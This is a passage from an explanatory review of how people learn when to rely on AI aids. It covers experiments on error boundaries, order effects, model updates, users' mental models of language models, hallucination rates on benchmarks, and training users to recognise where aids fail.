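Individual results would also have made it hard to see that accepting was profitable at all. Each acceptance either won 4 cents or lost 16, for an average gain of only 1 cent, so a player would need about 200 acceptances before the average was two standard errors above zero. If round 45 was about halfway, the whole game had fewer than 100 rounds. The estimate of 200 also assumes that the player already knows which objects to keep count of.

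Weak incentives can't explain everything. In the fourth version, accepting an object that fitted the rule lost 13 cents on average, the same as in the version with 85% errors inside the rule and none outside. Players had just as much reason to find the dangerous objects, but those objects were harder to find. If a quarter of all objects fitted the rule, then about a third of Marvin's mistakes fell on objects that didn't. A player who looked for a single rule behind all the mistakes, like the worker with the small circles, would never have found one.

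We can't tell from an average of 50% which of these problems was the main one. Again suppose that a quarter of the objects fitted the rule. If every player had learned to compute those, and a third of the players accepted the rest, the share of best choices would be 50%. It would also be 50% if everyone had tossed a coin. If losses made players compute more often for every object, their choices would improve for objects that fitted the rule and worsen for the rest, so the share could stay flat even while they learned.

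An experimenter could easily test whether the incentives were the problem. Raising the reward for accepting correct advice from 4 cents to about 7.5 would make accepting advice outside the rule worth 4 cents on average, as it was in the clean version. The experimenter could also ask players before each choice whether they expected Marvin to be right. If their predictions improved but their choices didn't, the problem would be the incentives.

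Bansal and colleagues also interpret another result as a failure, though the players may have been sensible. In the version where Marvin got 70% of the objects inside the rule wrong, fewer than half of players trusted Marvin in many rounds where it was right. But if the objects in those rounds fitted the rule, Marvin was right by luck, and distrust was the right policy because accepting its answers on such objects lost 10 cents on average.

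Some independent evidence suggests that people find partial reliability hard to represent. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, a set of conference slides, Walsh and Feigh (2023) report that untrained users judged an AI's performance on a task with maps fairly accurately overall, but tended to sort it into bins instead of placing it on a continuous scale. They did best in all-or-nothing cases. Someone who thinks this way would have to round both figures to represent an aid that is right 85% of the time on one kind of case and 15% on another. Rounding would have served players well here, since treating the aid as always right outside the rule and always wrong inside it leads to the best choices, but they would first have had to find the rule.

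### How much the game simplifies

Before analysing the results, Bansal and colleagues removed the quarter of workers with the lowest scores, to exclude people who weren't trying. That leaves about 19 in each version. This probably removed careless workers, but it must also have removed some who tried and failed, because a worker who never found the boundary would have scored low. If a quarter of workers never learned, dropping them would raise the measured success rate from 75% to 100%. The comparisons between versions are therefore safer than the claim that everyone learned the clean versions. A better way to find careless workers would have been a test unrelated to their scores, such as an object for which the instructions had given the answer.

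The "compute" button was also much better than any real alternative to an aid's advice. A doctor who rejects a program's forecast has only their own judgment to rely on, so they must learn both when the program tends to err and when they do. People in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots did have to use their own fallible judgment, but the aid displayed its confidence on every trial, so they didn't have to discover the pattern of its errors themselves.

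Researchers have done little to fill these gaps. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, still noted that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Updates that break a learned boundary

What people have learned about an aid can become harmful when its developers improve it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it fits users' experience with the old version. They measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

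For example, suppose the assembly line has 80 objects, ten of each combination of size, shape and colour. The old Marvin is wrong about the 20 small circles, so it is 75% accurate. An update raises its accuracy to 87.5%, but the ten remaining errors could be on different objects. The table shows earnings in cents.

| | Old version | Update wrong on large blue squares | Update wrong on small blue circles |
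|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | −80 | 120 | 120 |
| Compute small circles, accept the rest | 240 | 40 | 240 |
| Know the current boundary exactly | 240 | 280 | 280 |

If the new errors fall on large blue squares, a player who had learned the old boundary drops from 240 cents to 40, even though Marvin has become more accurate. A player who had learned nothing gains 200 cents and now earns more than the experienced player. The updated Marvin is still right on only 50 of the 60 objects it used to get right, so the update's compatibility is 83%. If the errors stay among the small circles, compatibility is 100%, and the experienced player loses nothing by playing as before.

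The same danger exists outside games. Bansal and colleagues tested machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that the methods did not produce compatible updates. This is unsurprising, because ordinary training rewards a program for being right more often but does not account for which cases users have come to trust it on. They proposed a training method that adds a penalty for each new error. Developers can adjust the penalty to choose how much accuracy to give up for compatibility.

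A high penalty makes sense only if users have learned something worth preserving. If the aid has a scattered boundary that nobody has learned, the more accurate update is better. Developers would have to find out whether users have learned the boundary, which they can't determine from the aid's accuracy alone. Warning users that the aid has changed would also help, but they still wouldn't know where its new errors are. In the example, the experienced player has to lose 16 cents on at least one large blue square to discover the new error, and more if they again start with a theory that is too narrow.

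### Does it matter what people see first?

In a game that shows results immediately, people can correct a wrong impression left by an unlucky start. Some experiments suggest that outside such games, people who first use an aid when it is performing at its worst may never come to trust it.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. A simulated classifier named each animal and highlighted the parts of the picture that supposedly supported the name. Of the 40 names, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Roughly half of the 111 people analysed had taken at least a year of university courses on insects, and the rest knew little about them. Participants judged each name for themselves and rated their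 trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five pictures.

The order of right and wrong answers affected only the people who knew about insects. Of the 28 who saw the right answers first, 21 said afterwards that their trust had started high and then dropped. Of the 27 who saw the wrong answers first, only 8 said their trust had risen, although every answer in the last part was right. Another 11 said they had never trusted the system, and 5 said their trust had fallen. One participant noticed the improvement but thought the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

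Nourani and colleagues also report that experts who saw the right answers first had higher average trust over the session. This is much weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because an unbiased observer would also show a large order effect. If each of an observer's eight ratings were simply the percentage of answers that had been right so far, the ratings would average about 80% with the right answers first and about 17% with the wrong ones first.

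The final judgments are a better test, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 pictures. Experts who had seen the right answers first gave significantly higher estimates of the system's accuracy than those who had seen them last, so the effect of order seems real. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). It is also unclear what the experts should have thought. A system that gets its first 21 answers wrong and its next 19 right appears to have been repaired, and someone deciding whether to accept its next answer should probably trust it.

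The people who knew little about insects overestimated the system's accuracy in either order. They couldn't recognise most of the errors, so they had little chance of noticing the order.

A later experiment, reported in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), tested whether the order in which people see a program's strengths and weaknesses affects their decisions. Students used a program that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. They had to decide whether the cooks had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four of the rules involved things the program recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Among the 110 students included in the results, those who saw the program's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated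 how well it recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that an early success leads people to rely on an aid too much, while an early failure makes them rely on themselves. They describe the group that saw the program's strengths first as having the better mental model, which would mean that a better mental model went with worse decisions. But this group's estimates were more accurate than the other group's only for the program's strengths, and users need to know its weaknesses to catch errors. Fatigue or haste may also have affected performance, because students who began with the strengths reached the difficult rules last.

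The order explained only about 6% of the variation in mistakes, and neither order helped students much in predicting the program's answers. Given a search and a picture from a video, students correctly predicted whether the program would count the picture as a match about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The half who had also seen explanations of the program's answers predicted no better than the others but were more confident.

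Larger experiments have found weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) recruited 713 people to check boxes that a fictitious AI had drawn around faces in blurred photographs. Participants had six seconds to confirm each box or move it. In the first of two experiments, the AI was right on 60% of the 40 pictures overall. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for some people, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed constant for the rest. The order of the AI's errors had a small effect on how closely people's answers matched the AI's, and no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was.

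In the second experiment, people checked a set of 40 pictures, and the AI was correct on 40%, 60% or 80% of them, depending on the group. They then checked another set, believing that the developers had updated the AI in between. This time it was correct on 60% for every group. The first version's accuracy did not affect how much people agreed with the second. Perhaps people will judge an aid afresh when they have reason to think it has changed.

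These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones. Pesenti and colleagues used less extreme orders, and their participants could look at each photograph and usually see where the face was. People who can check every answer don't need to rely much on their first impression of the aid. First impressions probably matter more when answers are hard to check, as long as people can recognise at least some of the early errors.

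### When the outcome comes late or never

Players on the assembly line learned the result of every choice immediately, but the doctor with the readmission program has to wait thirty days. A doctor who sends home five patients a day will have discharged about 150 others before the first patient's result arrives, and will have forgotten much of what made that patient unusual. A record of the advice and the outcome would preserve the facts in the program, but it would include the detail about the daughter next door only if the doctor wrote it down.

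Acting on advice can also hide whether it was right. Suppose the doctor sends a nurse to all 170 patients flagged in the earlier example, 80 of whom would otherwise have returned to hospital, and the visits prevent three-quarters of those returns. Only 20 flagged patients come back, so the flags look 12% accurate instead of 47%. That is below the one-in-six threshold for acting on a flag, so a doctor who judged the flags by these outcomes would stop sending nurses, even though the visits are the reason so few patients returned.

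In other jobs, people see outcomes only when they say yes. A bank officer who refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the officer wrongly believes that an aid is too generous to restaurant owners and refuses them all, there will be no repayments to show that the belief is wrong. An officer who wrongly trusts the aid's judgment of restaurants, and lends on its advice, will soon see defaults. Experience therefore tends to correct excessive trust in an aid but not excessive distrust. The players with the "compute" button did not have this problem, because they learned the right label whichever choice they made.

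People who never learn the outcome can still compare the aid's answers with their own, but this misleads them about where the aid fails. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the aid was right 80% of the time but disagreed with the person in 38 cases out of 100. A user who counts every disagreement as the aid's mistake will think it is only 62% accurate, even though the aid was right in 24 of those 38 cases. The user will also count the six cases that both got wrong as correct. Worse, the supposed errors will cluster in the kinds of case where the user is weak and most needs the aid.

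This helps to explain why feedback seemed to matter in the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined. But even with perfect feedback, the 30 or so cases in a typical experiment may contain too few errors to learn from. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a user can expect to see six mistakes, enough to suggest a pattern if they all have the same cause. If it is right 99% of the time, the user has a 74% chance of seeing none. Seeing six would take about 600 cases, and by then the developers may well have released a new version.

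## How do people judge what a general-purpose AI can do?

The players on the assembly line watched Marvin do the same job dozens of times. But a doctor may use a language model to shorten a letter, then to check a dose, and then to read a chart in a photograph, without having seen it do the second or third job before. To decide whether to rely on the model, the doctor has to generalise from its earlier answers.

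People often generalise about each other's abilities, and they are mostly right because human abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add. But a language model may solve a problem that most people can't and then miscount the mugs on a table. Researchers call the uneven boundary between what such a system can and can't do its "jagged frontier". It is an error boundary that covers every task, and no user will see more than a small part of it.

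### What people assume about an AI's abilities

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared what people assume about an AI with what they assume about other people. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another player had. The researchers told some participants that this player was a person and others that it was an AI. They had chosen language models whose scores in each topic roughly matched those of the human players. Two-thirds of participants saw the true scores after each set, and the rest never did.

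The researchers analysed these estimates with item response theory, a method widely used in educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability, *a*, and each question (or, in this study, each set of questions) a difficulty, *d*. The gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. In a common version of the theory,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and 88% if it is two points higher. Because many people answer the same questions, a computer can estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit their scores. The researchers did the same with the scores that participants had guessed for the other player. This separated how able each participant thought the other player was from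 how hard they thought each set was for that player.

On average, participants who never saw the true scores thought the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and that another person had beaten them by 0.8. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates over the first four to six sets and then changed them only slowly. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

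Expecting an AI to do well at trivia is less of a mistake now, because a current model would probably beat most people. Assuming that an AI's abilities rise and fall together may cause more trouble. Participants expected this across the four topics much more for an AI than for a person, although the true scores gave no reason for it. When a weak AI did badly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already guessed too low. In the fourth round, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average. People who think this way will rely on an AI too little in its best subjects and too much in its worst.

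Participants noticed some differences between topics. A version of the theory with a separate ability for each topic predicted their last few estimates slightly better than a version with a single ability. It typically gave an 18% chance to the estimate a participant made, compared with 16% for the single-ability version and 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random.

People also used their own performance to estimate how other people would do, but relied on it much less when estimating how the AI would do. When they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they expected another person to have done badly too, but their estimate for the AI hardly changed. This is sensible, because questions that are hard for people may not be hard for an AI. But instead they mostly just assumed that the AI was about equally good at everything.

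### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Participants first estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from mathematics to law. They use the term "human generalization function" for the link between what people have seen and what they then expect.

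For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the first answer didn't change people's expectations about the second. When it did, the changes were fairly regular, and a small language model trained on the responses could pick out which of two pairs had changed people's expectations 81% of the time. It predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one (46% against 32%). For example, people who saw an AI fail a simple question about colour would be likely to revise their view of how well it does chemistry, while a right answer would make little difference, which is a reasonable way to judge a person.

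Using one answer to predict whether the next will be right works less well for language models. One model, Llama-2 70B, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

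A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people choose to give it. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user may correctly conclude that the first model can do only arithmetic, and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the first model 100 questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user gives the second model all 300, and it answers 200 (67%) correctly. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses *L*, the user gains 100 from the first model and 200 − 100*L* from the second, so the user is worse off with the second whenever *L* is greater than 1.

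The researchers then scored eight real models on how well people's predicted expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest for a user willing to rely on any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, but lowest for a user who required 99%. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

This evidence is weaker than the example suggests. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about the questions a model got wrong. That confidence, by the researchers' formula, was about 61% to 63% for all eight models, so GPT-4 hardly differed from the rest. The score also doesn't go up when a model makes fewer mistakes. The example proves that a better model can do worse when people use it, but the test doesn't show that GPT-4 did. The test does suggest that people were not very suspicious of any model's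 wrong answers.

### Carrying an impression from task to task

People also carry their general impression of an AI into new tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

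Participants who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 points more confident, or 4 in a simpler analysis. This may be partly because some people give high numbers throughout, but that can't explain all of it, because the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's expectations on the next when the analysis left out their own final estimates.

Biswas and colleagues count any such carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. Someone who doesn't know how good an assistant is can reasonably take good work on one task as a sign of general quality. In this experiment, though, that inference would mislead anyone who went from pictures, where the AI was nearly always right, to grammar, where it was usually wrong.

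Within each task, people changed their minds too slowly, moving only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs, required. To find out how firmly participants held their first estimate, the researchers asked what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 70% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. Under the rule, one wrong answer should lower it to 63%, and ten rounds of grammar with three right answers should lower it to 49%. Someone who moves half as far would still be at 59% after those ten rounds, when the AI's true accuracy is 30%. Some of this slowness may come from errors in measuring how firmly people held their beliefs, since fewer than half of the updates passed the strictest quality check. Looser checks gave nearly the same result.

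People's choices followed their beliefs roughly as the acceptance rule requires. An extra 10 points of confidence in the AI raised the odds of letting it answer by about 21%, and an extra 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. The problem was their initial beliefs. People who generally trusted automation expected more of the AI before they had seen it do anything, as did people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire.

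### Does it matter if an AI fails at easy things?

If people expect an AI to find the same tasks hard as they do, a mistake on an easy task should alarm them more than one on a hard task. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 people and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant saw the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was random, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

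The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). The result was surprising because two earlier studies had found that people rate a system as less accurate when it fails at something easy. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors as long as it is clear, as they accept that a calculator can't hold a conversation. Both patterns in the experiment were simple enough to notice.

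But the average bids can't show whether people learned the pattern. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid little on simple ones and more on complex ones, and those bids could have the same average as the bids of someone who missed the pattern. The bids suggest that people reacted weakly to the number of failures. If the tool's record perfectly predicted how often it would fail, going from one failure in ten to five in ten would cut the value of using it by 20 cents, from 45 to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have been thinking of their own mistakes as well as the tool's.

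### Experts who learned which AI to trust

Skilled people who see results quickly can do better. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026, *AI, Take the Wheel*) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players in nine teams worked with 16 AI systems. The players knew the systems only by nicknames and had to find out what each was good at.

In one type of question, a moderator read out clues and the first player to buzz could answer. AI teammates could buzz too, unless the team "muted" them. A wrong early answer lost the team points and shut it out of the question. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team muted the AI immediately. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, and they captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. But they muted at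 the best moment only 9% of the time, and usually muted too late.

In the other type of question, each team first agreed on an answer without AI help, then saw suggestions from two AIs and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have been right 78% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time. This is complementary performance, which the experiments reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues rarely produced.

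The teams also seem to have learned over the tournament. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75%. The first figure is below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that it comes from few cases. In the in-person tournament, the AIs that teams chose first also tended to perform best.

These players had advantages that most users lack. They were experts at this kind of question, and soon found out which answers were right. They could also see an AI's answer before accepting it, whereas someone who lets an AI act without checking its output must rely on their general impression of the AI. The question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses. The AIs ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best, and players would have less to add to an AI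 that knew nearly everything they did.

### Where leading models go wrong in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that human intuition is a poor guide to what current models can do. The exam has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in 136 groups of four similar questions. Four people tried one question from each group, and the researchers kept only groups where at least three of the four got it right. (The first author, Oran Kelly, is not the Markelle Kelly who led the 2023 trivia study.)

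The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when a model had to get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, the average fell to 86%. Even a model that is right 99% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all 16 tries right only 85% of the time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that one answer in seven was wrong. The stricter figure matters to someone who uses a model for a long series of small jobs in which any mistake spoils the result.

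| | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right: mathematics and symbols | All 16 right: vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97% | 86% | 98% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96% | 81% | 98% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86% | 50% | 71% | 31% |

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Many wrong answers were nearly right, for example off by one, so they are hard to notice. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses in current models.

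People and models did badly on different kinds of question. In the full pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, where they made slips such as leaving out a letter. Models did best on mathematics and symbols and worst on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. In item response theory terms, a question's difficulty for people differs from its difficulty for models. The pattern is probably weaker in everyday use, because the researchers had kept only questions that at least one model had failed.

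A model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its group, and most groups with any failure had just one troublesome question. A user who sees a model miscount the keys in one picture therefore can't tell whether it will miscount them in the next.

Different models often failed on the same question, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong while mostly getting the other three right.

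### Switching to a different model

Some of what a user learns about one model still applies after switching to another. All 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* were less consistent on vision than on mathematics and symbols, so someone who has learned to check how one model reads pictures should keep checking with the next. The amount of checking needed varies a good deal between models, as the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shows. A model's place in its maker's range isn't a reliable guide to that amount, since the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon.

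Changing a setting can have as large an effect as changing models. Many models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. When Oran Kelly and colleagues lowered this setting from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for answering correctly on all 16 tries fell from 98% to 55% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 70% to 67% on vision. A user who lowers the setting to save money could lose the reliability they had come to expect on text, with little change on images.

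Models also differ in how they respond when they can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model doesn't get right, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than declining or answering only in part. In late 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

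Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, but not the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't get right. Its net score was 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and left 9 without a full answer, so its hallucination rate was about 57%. A hypothetical model with an accuracy of only 60% and a hallucination rate of 4% would give fewer than 2 wrong answers per 100 questions and leave about 38 unanswered. When the hypothetical model gave an answer, it would be right 97% of the time, compared with about 87% for Claude Fable 5.2.

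Someone used to the imaginary model could reasonably learn to trust every answer it gives. If they then trusted Claude Fable 5.2 in the same way, they would get more right answers but also accept about seven times as many wrong ones. Someone switching from Claude Fable 5.2 to the imaginary model might take its frequent refusals as a sign that it is a poor model, and double-check answers that hardly need it.

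Expressions of doubt are also hard to compare across models. On questions they failed, Anthropic's models hedged 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%, so a confident tone is less reason to trust an answer from some models than from others. Oran Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning.

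Rankings like these go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, on an older set of questions, Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 as the model that guessed least, with a rate of 17%. A user can get a rough idea of a new model by asking it ten obscure questions it is very unlikely to answer correctly. If the test's rates carried over to those questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would make up about six answers, and a model with a rate of 4% would probably make up none.

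## Can users be taught where an aid fails?

Learning where an aid fails by using it can be slow and costly, as it was for the players on the assembly line. The aid's developers usually know more, because they have tested it on many cases with known answers. They can give users a single accuracy figure, a general lesson, a set of staged failures, or a description of the cases the aid gets wrong. More specific teaching takes more work to prepare, and it has improved joint performance on some tasks but made no difference on others.

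### Stating how often the aid is right

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how a stated accuracy figure affects people's use of a model's advice. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers read information about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some workers read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and some got no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four models made the same predictions on these 40 dates, so any difference in how people treated the advice came from the stated figure.

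People told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those told 60% or 70% or given no figure. Halfway through, a screen showed everyone how often they and the model had been right on the first 20 dates. The model's score was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it, down from about 6%.

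In a second experiment with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model's record on the first half was either 55% or perfect. The stated figure still had a detectable effect after a perfect record, but no longer did after a 55% record. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people and a wider gap between the stated figures (50% and 90%), the figure had some influence even after a poor record.

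Users can reasonably let experience override a stated accuracy, because developers measure accuracy on test cases that may differ from the user's own. The user's record comes from the right cases but is short, so how much it should count depends on how far it is from the stated figure. If a model is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer out of 20 right is about 1 in 17,000, so a user who sees that record should conclude that the 90% doesn't apply to their cases. The chance of 16 or fewer is about 13%, so getting 16 out of 20 right is little reason to reject the figure.

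Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, but didn't report whether the accuracy figure improved their final predictions. People may have used the feedback sensibly. They tended to trust the model more if its record was better than their own, which is roughly in line with the acceptance rule, except when that record fell far short of the model's stated accuracy. A developer who overstates an aid's accuracy may therefore discourage people from using an aid that is still more accurate than they are.

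### General lessons about machine learning

General lessons on machine learning explain why these systems fail, but not which cases a particular aid gets wrong. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied whether such lessons change how much ordinary people rely on a model.

Users would probably benefit most from learning that a model does worse on cases unlike those it was trained on. But a doctor who knows this still has to work out which patients differ from those in the readmission program's training records. A patient who seems unusual on one ward may be common in records from a hundred hospitals, and an ordinary-looking patient may belong to a group that the records hardly cover.

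How accurate the doctor's guesses must be depends on the aid. In the earlier example of routine and unusual cases, rough guesses were good enough while the aid had an obvious weakness, but could do harm once the aid improved. A general lesson may also make people trust the aid more, as explanations seem to have done in experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues and by Rismani and colleagues.

### Meeting failures in training

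Many people who have heard that an aid can fail don't act on that warning until they have seen it fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults themselves, so they had the skills to check the aid's work.

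In a second session, the students trained with the aid. The researchers warned everyone that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, it failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about both. For the others, it handled all ten correctly.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

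| | Met missed alarms in training | Only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 19 | 14 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The groups were tiny (the percentages for the first missed alarm fit two people out of 11 and eight out of 10), but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was gone by the second missed alarm, because the warned students had learned from the first to watch the system. So training taught people something they could have learned on the job, but it let them make their first mistake in a simulator. That benefit is large if the first missed alarm could kill someone, and small if it would only waste a few minutes.

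Training with missed alarms did not protect students from the aid's wrong diagnosis. Both groups looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses, and most people in each group ordered the wrong repair. Those who caught the mistake had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by their group in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training instead. The students checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterward but didn't watch the system any more closely when there was no alarm. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the functions they had seen fail. This is sensible when a machine's parts may differ in quality, but it means that a trainer has to stage a failure of each function and know in advance how each one fails.

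The rate of staged failures in training matters too. The aid missed 20% of faults in training and 14% in the test, so the trained students' extra watchfulness suited the test. If the aid missed only one fault in a thousand in real use, the same training might lead people to spend hours checking and find few missed faults.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of research on both kinds of error, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results for wrong diagnoses fit that conclusion, but those for missed alarms suggest it is too pessimistic, since training cut the number of people who overlooked the first missed alarm by more than three-quarters.

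### Choosing which cases to teach

A developer who wants to teach users where an aid fails could start with a list of its errors. But a user needs lessons only about the cases they would otherwise handle badly. The value of a rule for a group of cases is

gain = errors the user makes there now − errors the user would make by following the rule

In the example with 60 routine and 40 unusual cases, a user who always accepts the advice makes 18 errors on the unusual cases. A rule to ignore the aid on those cases would reduce the errors to 10, a gain of 8. A rule to follow the aid on routine cases would not help this user, who already does so. A user who never accepts the advice would gain 9 from the rule about routine cases and nothing from the rule about unusual ones.

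Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used this idea to choose teaching examples. They assume that a person who meets a new case remembers similar examples and does what worked there, or falls back on old habits if nothing similar comes to mind. Each example therefore covers a region of similar cases. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the example and region that would prevent the most remaining errors.

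Choosing one example at a time may miss the best combination, but the researchers proved a limit on how much this can cost:

errors left ≤ (1 − 1/*e*) × errors left by the best set + (1/*e*) × errors with no teaching

Since *e* is about 2.718, the weights are about 63% and 37%. If untaught people make 30 errors per hundred cases and the best possible set of examples would cut that to 10, the set the algorithm chooses leaves at most about 17. The proof holds only for people who learn as the model assumes and never apply a lesson to cases where it gives the wrong advice.

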